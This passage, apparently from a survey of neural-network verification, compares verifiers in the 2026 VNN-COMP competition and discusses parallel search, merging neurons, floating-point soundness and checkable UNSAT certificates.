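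On a single GPU, sharing cuts and learned clauses is easier because all subproblems are in the same memory. BICCOS applies one set of cuts to the entire batch, and NeuralSAT combines clause learning with a parallel beam search. However, all subproblems in a batch start together, so a conflict found in one can help only later batches. With 4,096 subproblems per batch, the verifier may bound thousands that a one-at-a-time search would have skipped.

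The same trade-off appears between whole queries. In explanation tasks like the one with traffic signs, the usual method tests one pixel at a time, and each query depends on the answers to the previous ones, so the queries cannot simply all run at once. FaVeX, the tool presented in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026), processes some pixels in batches with a binary search and others one by one, switching between the two as it runs. It also reuses branches from earlier queries.

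Residual reasoning has so far developed separately from parallel search. Elboher and colleagues tested AR4 with one core per run, and neither of Marabou 2.0's two parallel modes carries over results from a smaller network to its refinement. Input splitting would suit a combination of the two, because an input box covers the same inputs in the merged network and in its refinement. A worker that kept its box could reuse its own clauses after each refinement, subject to the guard conditions, without communicating with the others. But refinement may make a hard box easy, or an easy box hard unless the verifier has already proved it safe. To keep all cores busy, the workers would have to exchange boxes between refinements, along with their clauses.

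## How the methods compare on shared benchmarks

Most of the results so far come from papers whose authors picked the queries, time limits and rival tools themselves. Such results can show that a change improved one verifier, but they can't be used to rank verifiers from different research groups. The organisers of VNN-COMP, the annual competition, run every tool on the same queries and publish the results.

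### How the competition scores a verifier

In 2026, researchers proposed benchmarks, which are sets of related queries, and the participants voted on them. The 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for formed the regular track, which had 3,373 queries. Six others formed an extended track with 245 queries. Whoever proposed a benchmark also set its time limits.

Each team chose one of three Amazon cloud machines that cost about the same to rent. One has 64 processor cores and no GPU, another has 32 cores and a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, and the third, which no team chose, has 8 cores and a smaller GPU. Teams could also adjust their tool's settings for each benchmark. NNV's developers did so, while NeuralSAT's developers say their tool runs without tuning.

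A tool earns 10 points for each correct SAT or UNSAT answer, loses 150 for each wrong one, and gets nothing for a timeout or an "unknown". Fast answers earn no bonus. The organisers score each tool on a benchmark as a percentage of the best tool's points, counting negative totals as zero. The highest possible score in the regular track is 2,400.

This scoring method gives every benchmark the same weight, so each query is worth more in a smaller benchmark. The smallest, cersyve, has 12 queries about safety certificates for controllers, each worth about 8.3 points. The largest, safeNLP, has 1,080 queries about sentence classifiers, each worth about 0.09 points.

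### The regular track

The table gives the scores that Ladner and colleagues report for eight of the thirteen entrants.

| Place | Tool | Score | Solved (of 3,373) | Main technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | linear bounds with optimised slopes, branch-and-bound, cuts |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, branch-and-bound |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | zonotopes, branch-and-bound |
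| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | clause learning with linear bounds |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | star sets |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | zonotopes, splitting of inputs and neurons |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | linear bounds, branch-and-bound |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | attack, then linear bounds without search |

The top two tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, are far ahead of the rest but close to each other. Both scored 100 on 13 of the 24 benchmarks. More than half of α,β-CROWN's 65.4-point lead comes from one benchmark of 45 traffic-sign queries, where it found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22.

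The winning team, α,β-CROWN, proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, but these do not seem to explain its win. Vibecheck scored slightly more than α,β-CROWN on those seven (646.1 to 643.9), and α,β-CROWN scored 100 on each of the other 17. The seven benchmarks did lower the scores of lower-ranked tools. PyRAT, for example, averaged 54 points on them and 84 on the rest.

A tool's score also depends on how many benchmarks it can handle. Bright solved more queries than NNV but scored lower because it has results on 11 benchmarks and NNV has results on 19. Wrong answers are penalized, so NeuralSAT scored zero on safeNLP despite solving 963 of its 1,080 queries. Without the penalties, NeuralSAT's total score would have been about 1,866, ahead of PyRAT.

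ACT's result on a benchmark of 200 robustness queries for vision transformers deserves caution. The tool reported UNSAT for all 200, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. The benchmark's proposers had removed most queries with known counterexamples and warn that it may therefore not expose unsound verifiers. Because scores are relative to the best tool, ACT's result lowered α,β-CROWN's score by 38.5 points, but leaving that result out would not change the order of the first four tools.

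### Which techniques work where

The next table shows how many queries each tool solved on ten benchmarks, ordered by number of network inputs. A dash means the results list no solved queries for that tool, because it either timed out on every query or did not take part.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | NNV | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
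| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 183 | 177 | 184 |
| lsnc (controller stability) | 6 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | – | 9 | – |
| safeNLP | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,047 | 963 | 899 | 897 |
| 3-SAT formulas | 2–100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 | 100 | 50 | 99 |
| cora (fully connected classifiers) | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 152 | 152 | 150 | 151 | 104 | 140 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 | 137 | 105 | – |
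| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 | 63 | – | – |
| Certified training | 3,072 or more | 60 | 38 | 33 | 16 | 20 | 3 | – |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 200 | 177 | 178 | 110 | 136 | 90 | – |
| VGG-16 | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 15 | – | – |

The competition results don't record which kind of splitting a tool used on each query, so linking results to techniques takes some inference. PyRAT's developers say it splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. α,β-CROWN also split inputs on ACAS Xu in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

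Input splitting is very effective on ACAS Xu. Three tools solved all 186 queries within 116 seconds each, and CORA missed only two. Zonotopes and linear bounds do about equally well here, because both become tight once the boxes are small. NNV was slower. On one UNSAT query, PyRAT took 1.7 seconds, α,β-CROWN 2.2, nnenum 6.3, CORA 6.8 and NNV 34.6. Star sets alone don't explain NNV's slowness, because nnenum uses them too.

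A query can be hard even when the network has few inputs, as in the lsnc benchmark. Its network has only 275 parameters and six inputs, which describe the state of a small drone. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the queries UNSAT, and they proved all 68 UNSAT queries. NNV and PyRAT found only some of the counterexamples. The input boxes cover a large part of the state space, so the search needs a great many subproblems, as in the earlier clipping experiments. Because the time limit is only about 27 seconds per query, a tool has to bound subproblems very quickly or need very few of them.

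SafeNLP lies between the two regimes. Its networks have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons and 30 inputs, too many to split each one in half. Of the 418 UNSAT queries, PyRAT proved 387, CORA 258 and NNV 254. Most of the SAT queries were easy for every tool in the table.

The gaps between tools are larger on the image networks, where neuron splitting is the natural choice. For CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN proved 127 queries UNSAT, compared with 104 for NeuralSAT, 93 for NNV and 88 for PyRAT. CORA also entered this benchmark but solved no queries. Its combined splitting works for controllers and for the smaller fully connected classifiers in the cora benchmark, but not for residual networks with millions of parameters. PyRAT also uses zonotopes, so the abstract domain alone can't explain CORA's result. PyRAT's developers attribute its handling of larger networks to fast GPU computation and neuron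 splitting.

Bright, a new program that combines the published ideas of DeepPoly, α-CROWN and β-CROWN, proved 89 of the CIFAR-100 queries, 38 fewer than α,β-CROWN. The gap gives a rough idea of how much the newer additions to α,β-CROWN help. Cuts, clipping and better branching probably account for part of it, but years of engineering may too, and the competition results can't separate these effects.

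Clause learning gave NeuralSAT no advantage over α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Bright even on the benchmark built from 3-SAT formulas, where one might expect SAT-solving techniques to help. The formulas have up to 100 variables each, and all four tools solved all 100 queries. NNV identified all 50 solvable formulas but did not prove any of the others unsolvable.

In the extended track, the isomorphic_acasxu benchmark uses a new format that lets one query refer to several networks. PyRAT, whose developers added relational zonotopes for such queries, proved 40 of the 50 queries UNSAT, compared with 34 for Vibecheck and 28 for CORA. α,β-CROWN proved the most, with 46.

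### A baseline without search

SuperSimple, the baseline that stops after α-CROWN and never splits, ran on the machine without a GPU. It still solved 1,551 queries, or 46% of the regular track, and placed ahead of ACT and nnenum, which both use branch-and-bound.

SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. A simple attack is thus nearly enough for SAT queries, and verifiers differ mostly in how many proofs they find. More than half of the 1,551 queries SuperSimple solved come from safeNLP. On the other 23 benchmarks, it solved 32% of the queries and α,β-CROWN solved 91%.

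Some benchmarks no longer distinguish good tools from simple ones. On malbeware, a set of 150 queries for malware classifiers, SuperSimple solved 149. On cora it solved 147, while the best tools solved 152. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet it proved nothing, because the proposers had filtered out every query that plain CROWN could prove. Such filtering keeps a benchmark hard but also exaggerates the weakness of incomplete methods, since ordinary use includes the easy queries it removes.

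### A verifier written with an AI coding tool

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. Vibecheck combines linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, α-CROWN-style slope optimisation, mixed-integer programming and a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that its developers call "maybe new". It solved 98% as many queries as α,β-CROWN, which builds on papers going back to 2018, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers for it.

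The result suggests that a small team can now rebuild the published state of the art quickly, but it is weak evidence of what the AI tool contributed on its own. Bak has worked on verifiers for years, including nnenum, which placed eleventh. Someone without that background might not have known which methods to combine or how to recognise a bug. Bak also helps to organise the competition and co-proposed three of its regular benchmarks. This doesn't seem to have helped Vibecheck, since α,β-CROWN scored 100 on all three and Vibecheck scored 100 on two.

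### What remains undecided

α,β-CROWN left 209 regular-track queries unsolved. Of these, 190 concern the robustness of image classifiers and come from just five benchmarks: vision transformers (77), CIFAR-100 (40), cora (28), TinyImageNet (23) and certified training (22).

The certified-training benchmark comes from the six networks mentioned earlier. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 queries, and those timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing. The table gives the percentages for each network, out of 10,000 test images. The last column adds the timeouts to the images proved robust, which gives the highest possible certified accuracy, reached if every undecided query is UNSAT.

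| Data and perturbation | Network | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Proved robust | Timeouts | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 |
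| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 |

For the smaller CIFAR-10 perturbation, we can't tell which network is more robust because some queries timed out. The standard network has the higher proved figure, but the wide one could be more robust if enough of its undecided queries are UNSAT. A researcher who compared only the proved figures might discard the more robust network because it is harder to verify.

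Timeouts are rarer at 8/255, although the boxes are four times as wide. This fits the earlier finding that training with interval bounds restricts the weights. Training for a larger perturbation restricts them more, which makes the network easier to verify but less accurate on ordinary images.

For the competition, Konstantin Kaulen sampled ten queries per network based on how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them. The 60 queries included 18 on which it had timed out. This selection should favour the other tools, since they could have solved some of those 18, but none solved more queries in total. With a limit of about six minutes per query, α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20.

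### Comparison with 2025

The 2025 competition used the same point values and the same choice of machines. However, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a regular track with only 16 benchmarks, and scores depend on the best entrant each year, so the totals can't be compared. The order of the seven tools that competed in both years can be:

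| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | CORA | NNV | nnenum | SobolBox |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | NNV | CORA | nnenum | SobolBox |

Only two pairs of adjacent tools swapped ranks between 2025 and 2026. PyRAT ran on the machine without a GPU in 2025 and on a GPU machine in 2026, so its rise may not come from a better algorithm. NeuralSAT's developers listed the same code version in both years, so its drop behind PyRAT probably reflects changes in the benchmarks, penalties and competing tools more than in NeuralSAT itself.

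### How far tools complement one another

A ranking by total score may not show that a tool solves queries no other tool can. In the Leiden University doctoral thesis *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) measured this for eight complete verifiers, five that run on CPUs and three that use a GPU. The experiments covered 79 image classifiers from the literature, with 100 images each, and took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time. The tools ran with their default settings, as a new user would run them.

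The table gives results for the five CPU-based tools on ReLU networks with a perturbation of 0.012 per pixel. Each query ran on one core with 3 gigabytes of memory and a one-hour time limit. "Unique" is the number of queries that no other tool in the table solved, which König calls the marginal contribution.

| Tool | MNIST: solved (of 2,500) | MNIST: unique | CIFAR-10: solved (of 2,500) | CIFAR-10: unique |
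|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 16 | 841 | 31 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 18 | 76 | 8 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 20 | 400 | 0 |
| Neurify | 871 | 26 | 915 | 119 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 23 | 307 | 0 |
| At least one tool | 1,913 | | 972 | |

On MNIST, VeriNet solved the most queries but the fewest that no other tool solved. BaBSB, a version of Bunel and colleagues' branch-and-bound, solved a fifth as many queries as VeriNet but more that no other tool solved. Marabou became more valuable at larger perturbations. Over nine perturbation sizes from 0.004 to 0.04, it solved 784 MNIST queries that no other CPU-based tool solved, the highest such count of the five.

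Combining the best verifiers gave a modest gain, although König concludes that they strongly complement each other. With half an hour each, VeriNet and nnenum together solved 1,817 MNIST queries, 18 more than VeriNet alone solved in an hour. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963, 48 more than Neurify alone.

The tools also complement each other partly because they can read different files. Neurify needs its input images in a particular format, which explains most of its failures on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the processor-based tools failed mostly because of unsupported network structures or undefined errors. These failures matter to an engineer who needs an answer, but they are weak evidence about the algorithms.

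Counting the queries that only one tool solved can also understate a strong tool. Among the three GPU tools, α,β-CROWN solved the most MNIST queries on ReLU networks, 2,247 of 2,500, but at least one of the other two also solved each of them. König therefore also computes the Shapley value, which averages a tool's contribution over every possible order of adding the tools to a portfolio. α,β-CROWN had the highest Shapley value of the three on MNIST, with 42% of the total.

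GPUs cost more to rent, so König repeated the comparison with equal budgets. The GPU machine cost 46.9 times as much per hour, which reduces a one-hour limit to about 77 seconds for the GPU tools. They were still the most cost-efficient in many settings, but on tanh networks VeriNet solved many queries that α,β-CROWN did not.

These experiments used tools from 2022 or earlier, and portfolios have less to gain in 2026. α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the queries in the regular track, so adding every other entrant could solve at most 209 more. Developers tune their tools for the competition, though, so a newcomer using default settings may gain more from running two verifiers than these results suggest.

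### Where merging and residual reasoning stand

None of the thirteen tool descriptions for 2026 mentions merging neurons or residual reasoning. CORA's developers have published a merging method, but their description of the competition entry covers only zonotopes, splitting and a step that narrows the search to possible unsafe inputs. Marabou, the verifier inside most of the merging tools described earlier, is not listed among the entrants for 2025 or 2026. Two entrants did reuse failed branches on a fixed network, α,β-CROWN through cuts and NeuralSAT through learned clauses.

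The absence of merging tools from the competition is not evidence that merging fails, because an entry needs to read many kinds of network and run reliably on a rented machine, and research prototypes often can't. Merging could in principle run in front of any verifier, including the winner, but the published papers have not tested that combination. They mostly compare Marabou-based loops with each other, or with Marabou alone, on ACAS Xu and small image classifiers.

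Those comparisons also can't show how merging would rank. AR4, the residual-reasoning tool, had one core for two hours per query, or 7,200 core-seconds, and left 7 of its 180 safety queries undecided. In the competition, three tools solved every ACAS Xu query within a limit of 116 seconds on a 32-core GPU machine, or about 3,700 core-seconds plus the GPU. The two sets of queries may differ, though, and GPU time can't be converted directly into core-seconds.

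In König's data, Marabou solved 1,001 queries on MNIST networks with an hour per query, and α,β-CROWN solved 2,247. CNN-Abs, which cuts connections in convolutional networks, solved 13% more queries than Marabou alone in its own experiments. If that gain carried over, Marabou would reach about 1,130. To match α,β-CROWN, a merging method would have to more than double the number of queries Marabou solves, or else use a faster verifier.

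Several tools already solve every ACAS Xu query, many of them in a few seconds, so merging neurons could save a little time there but could not increase the number of solved queries. The cora benchmark would be a better test. Its networks are fully connected, which suits merging, and have seven layers of 250 neurons. The best tools left 28 of its 180 queries undecided at about 30 seconds each. Sorting the neurons into types before merging would enlarge each network to as many as 3,500 hidden neurons with two types, or 7,000 with four, and merging would have to offset this growth within the same 30 seconds.

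## Wrong answers and checkable proofs

The competition organisers can test a SAT answer by running the network on the counterexample. They have no comparable test for UNSAT, so they accept an UNSAT answer unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Accepting most of the proofs in the last section therefore means trusting the program that reported them.

A verifier can give a wrong answer even when its method has been proved sound, because the proof is about the algorithm and programmers can make mistakes when they implement it. Until 2026, each tool also needed its own parser for the competition's query format, which had no well-defined syntax, and the tools differed in what they accepted.

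Rounding is a subtler cause of wrong answers. A verifier rounds when it computes bounds, but it can compensate by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This doesn't account for the network's own rounding when it runs, because the theorem describes a network that computes with real numbers.

### Rounding in the deployed network

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0, while in 64-bit arithmetic it gives 1. The order matters too, since 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in both formats. A neuron may add up hundreds of products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch.

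Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit this gap. They modified an MNIST classifier to misbehave only when it runs at a particular precision or adds numbers in a particular order. Its accuracy is normally 98.11%, but 0.11% when it misbehaves. One version scored 0.11% on a graphics processor when it classified images one at a time and 98.11% when it classified them in batches of ten.

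They then ran ten verifier set-ups, including β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly and DeepZ, on the first 100 test images.

| What triggers the misbehaviour | Set-ups that detected it (of 10) |
|---|---|
| precision | 0 |
| order of additions, easy to detect | 10 |
| order of additions, harder | 4 |
| order of additions, hardest | 0 |

The hardest version never misbehaved in the eight environments they tried, so missing it did no harm there. They argue that a verifier should find it anyway, because engineers can rarely list every order a complex system might use.

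Szász and colleagues also prove that the failures extend beyond these tools. Interval analysis always encloses the real-number sum, and it encloses the rounded sum if the verifier adds in the same order as the deployed network. But if the deployed network may add in any order, the intervals miss a possible result for some inputs. They offer no verifier that avoids the problem, and they expect a practical one to need strong assumptions about the deployment environment, such as a fixed order of operations that the verifier can follow.

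These networks were built to deceive a verifier, so they are weak evidence about ordinary ones. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested both kinds of network. Lipschitz-based certification computes a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the winning class's lead over a rival can change with distance from the input. If the lead is 2, L is 5 and the allowed Euclidean distance is 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 1.5, so the label cannot change.

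Murray attacked an existing certifier that has a machine-checked correctness proof and computes in exact fractions, so the remaining weak point is rounding in the network. The certifier issued false certificates for ordinary 32-bit networks on three image datasets, but only at distances between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. A search around the certified test images found no false certificates at the standard distances of 0.141 to 0.3.

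The result changed when Murray altered the weights so that large constants enter the last hidden layer and cancel at the output. This hardly affects the network in real arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic rounding errors remain after the constants cancel. The altered MNIST network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at distance 0.3. The search refuted 24 of these certificates. For CIFAR-10 it refuted 370, or 7.9% of the certified images. The search can miss counterexamples, so the true number of wrong certificates may be higher for both networks.

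Murray's own certifier bounds how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the region, and requires the lead to exceed this amount as well. It rejected every certificate that the search had refuted, and it reduced certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10. The theory behind it has machine-checked proofs, but the Python program used in the tests does not.

Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network, including its rounding, with tools made for ordinary software. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives results for eight such tools on 912 tasks each. When no tool had a model of the mathematical library, CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 false alarms. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750 tasks. PeSCo declared ten faulty programs correct. Modelling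 the rounding exactly therefore leaves most tasks undecided and does not protect against errors in the tools.

### Penalties in the 2026 competition

In the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the thirteen tools received penalties for wrong answers.

| Tool | Penalties | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | safeNLP 661, sixteen others 294 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
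| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, three others 4 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU 14 |
| ACT | 10 | distribution shift 7, ACAS Xu 3 |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generation 2 |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench 1 |

Ladner and colleagues label these counts "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE means counterexample. A tool can thus be penalized for declaring an unsafe query UNSAT, which is a failure of soundness, or for answering SAT without a valid counterexample. Agate's total comes largely from invalid counterexamples, caused by a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them, so many of its SAT verdicts were probably right.

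NeuralSAT received 86 penalties on SafeNLP. It proved 390 of the 418 UNSAT queries, so at most 28 of the penalties were on UNSAT queries and at least 58 were on queries that have a counterexample. On the latter, it either claimed a false proof or supplied a bad counterexample, but the published counts don't separate the two.

A low penalty count is also weak evidence of soundness. SobolBox samples inputs and answers UNSAT if the sampled outputs avoid the forbidden condition. Its developer describes this method as unsound, yet it got credit for 204 UNSAT answers and received only two penalties. ACT claimed to have proved all 200 vision-transformer queries and received no penalty for this, because no other tool produced a counterexample.

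### Exact inputs for counterexamples

Checking a counterexample also involves rounding, so earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small fixed amount. In the two-neuron network, y never exceeds 2 on the input square, so the query asking for an input with y > 2 is UNSAT. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, the point (1.0001, 0) would count as a counterexample, since y is 2.0002 there. One tool could prove the query UNSAT while another reported this point as a counterexample, and both answers would be correct under the rules.

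In 2026 the organisers therefore required the input to satisfy its constraints exactly. They ran the network on each counterexample themselves, using a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime library on an ordinary processor, and ignored any output the tool had reported. If the computed output also met the forbidden condition exactly, the counterexample was correct and could overturn another tool's UNSAT answer. If the output missed the condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but its counterexample could not overturn another tool's answer.

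The new rule stops a tolerance from enlarging the input region, but contradictory answers can still both score. The point (1, 0) lies inside the square and gives y = 2, which is within the output tolerance, so a SAT answer with this point would score as much as a proof of UNSAT. Ladner and colleagues also acknowledge that the reference run is itself subject to rounding, so a counterexample very close to the boundary can be valid in one environment and invalid in another.

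### Queries with known answers

Comparing tools reveals an error only if at least one tool is right, but a benchmark with known answers can reveal an error even if every tool is wrong. SAT ReLU is one such benchmark, built from 3-SAT formulas. The formulas have 2 to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable, so the largest networks have about 700 hidden neurons. All the networks have a single hidden layer, so the benchmark would not reveal errors that appear only in deep or convolutional networks.

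The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, which uses larger networks and hides counterexamples where standard gradient attacks are unlikely to find them. SuperSimple relies entirely on such an attack to find counterexamples, and it found none in the 60 queries. α,β-CROWN found 45, Vibecheck 39, NeuralSAT 13 and PyRAT 7.

This makes the benchmark useful for catching verifiers that answer UNSAT too readily. NeuralSAT got credit for 14 UNSAT answers and eight penalties, at least seven of which must have been for queries with a known counterexample. α,β-CROWN answered 59 queries correctly and was penalized on the remaining one. The penalty for a wrong answer is 15 times the credit for a correct one, so α,β-CROWN scored below Vibecheck, which solved 53.

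For 2026, the organisers still judged disagreements by whether a tool could produce a counterexample. They plan to explore using the known answers directly.

### Certificates for UNSAT answers

Benchmarks can catch a faulty verifier, but they can't show that a particular answer is right. With proof production, the verifier returns a certificate with each UNSAT answer, and an independent checker confirms the certificate. An engineer then has to trust only the checker, which can be a short program because it doesn't search.

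For "can y exceed 2.5?", the certificate can be the branch-and-bound tree with a few multipliers at each closed leaf:

| Leaf | Bound inside the leaf | Multiples of the input limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| neuron 1 inactive | y ≤ 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1 | 0.5 × (x1 ≤ 1), 0.5 × (−x2 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| both active | y = 2·x1 | 2 × (x1 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | y = x1 + x2 | 1 × (x1 ≤ 1), 1 × (x2 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |

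The checker confirms that the leaves cover all phase combinations, that the bound in each leaf follows from the weights and phases, and that the multiples add up to a limit below 2.5. The verifier may have found the multipliers with rounded arithmetic, but the checker can redo the sums in exact fractions, so poor multipliers can loosen the limit but can't make it false. By Farkas' lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

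Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz used this idea to add proof production to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). The certificate is a proof tree that follows Marabou's splits, so its size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), Elboher, Isac and colleagues report that large proofs take up much of the verifier's memory, and that the verifier has to switch off optimisations that the proof mechanism doesn't support.

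Suppose the tree for an ACAS Xu query has a million leaves, each with one 8-byte multiplier for each of the 300 hidden neurons. The multipliers alone take up 2.4 gigabytes. Checking each leaf requires about one pass through the network's 13,000 weights, so checking the whole tree requires about 13 billion multiplications. A processor can do these in a few seconds with floating-point arithmetic, but exact fractions take much longer.

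A certificate can instead record only the tree, at perhaps 2 bytes per split, or 2 megabytes for a million splits. The checker must then prove every leaf again. If that takes a linear program of 0.1 seconds per leaf, a single core needs 28 hours. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, NeurIPS 2025) uses a tree of this kind. Its format records the neuron phases of each branch, and different branch-and-bound tools can write it for one checker to read.

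Both kinds of certificate apply to the network as computed in real arithmetic. They protect against bugs and rounding in the verifier, but the networks of Szász and colleagues could have a valid certificate and still behave incorrectly when deployed. Ruling that out would also require a bound on the network's own rounding errors, such as Murray's. Requiring UNSAT certificates is a long-term goal for VNN-COMP.

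### Proofs over a smaller network

Merging neurons could shorten certificates, since a smaller network usually needs fewer splits. But a proof about the smaller network applies to the original only if the smaller network over-approximates it. Elboher and colleagues therefore propose a certificate with two independent parts: a proof that the smaller network is safe and a proof that it over-approximates the original. Their procedure adds proof production to the merge-and-refine loop. Any verifier can check each smaller network without producing proofs, and the procedure generates both proofs once a check returns UNSAT.

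Producing proofs only after an UNSAT answer avoids writing them for networks that turn out to be too coarse. But the verifier must then solve the same query again with some optimisations switched off. If it runs out of time, the procedure refines the network, which makes it larger and probably even harder to verify.

The paper's over-approximation proof covers CORA's method, which removes neurons and adds their weighted ranges to the next layer's biases. In one example, three neurons have the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], and their weights into the output are 1, 1 and −5. Their combined contribution is between −0.55 and −0.45, and this interval becomes the output's bias. The checker recomputes the interval and confirms that the other weights are unchanged, then does the same for each layer. It doesn't have to choose which neurons to merge, so it has little enough work to do that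 exact arithmetic is practical.

The safety proof comes from Marabou, which doesn't normally handle biases that are intervals. Elboher and colleagues describe two ways to express them. One replaces the equation for a neuron with two inequalities, one for each end of the interval. The other adds an input that can take any value in the interval and feeds directly into the neuron. When they apply these encodings to their example, they use −0.05 and 0.45 as the ends of the bias interval, but they give those numbers as the limits for the network's output, not for the removed neurons. A checker that recomputed the interval would catch this mistake.

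Marabou's proof production and CORA's merging already existed. Elboher and colleagues contribute the procedure, the encodings and the proof rules, but had not yet implemented or tested the combination. They expect smaller proofs and plan to measure proof size, verification time and checking time. The saving is uncertain because a smaller network has looser output bounds and can need more splits to prove safe.

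The framework accepts any abstraction that has a proof rule. For the merging in CEGAR-NN, a checker could compare each merged weight with the two it replaces, and confirm that the neurons have the same type and that their incoming values are never negative. Elboher and colleagues also want to add residual reasoning. Each clause carried over from a smaller network would then need a proof that the branch failed in that network and a check that the guard conditions hold in the refined one.
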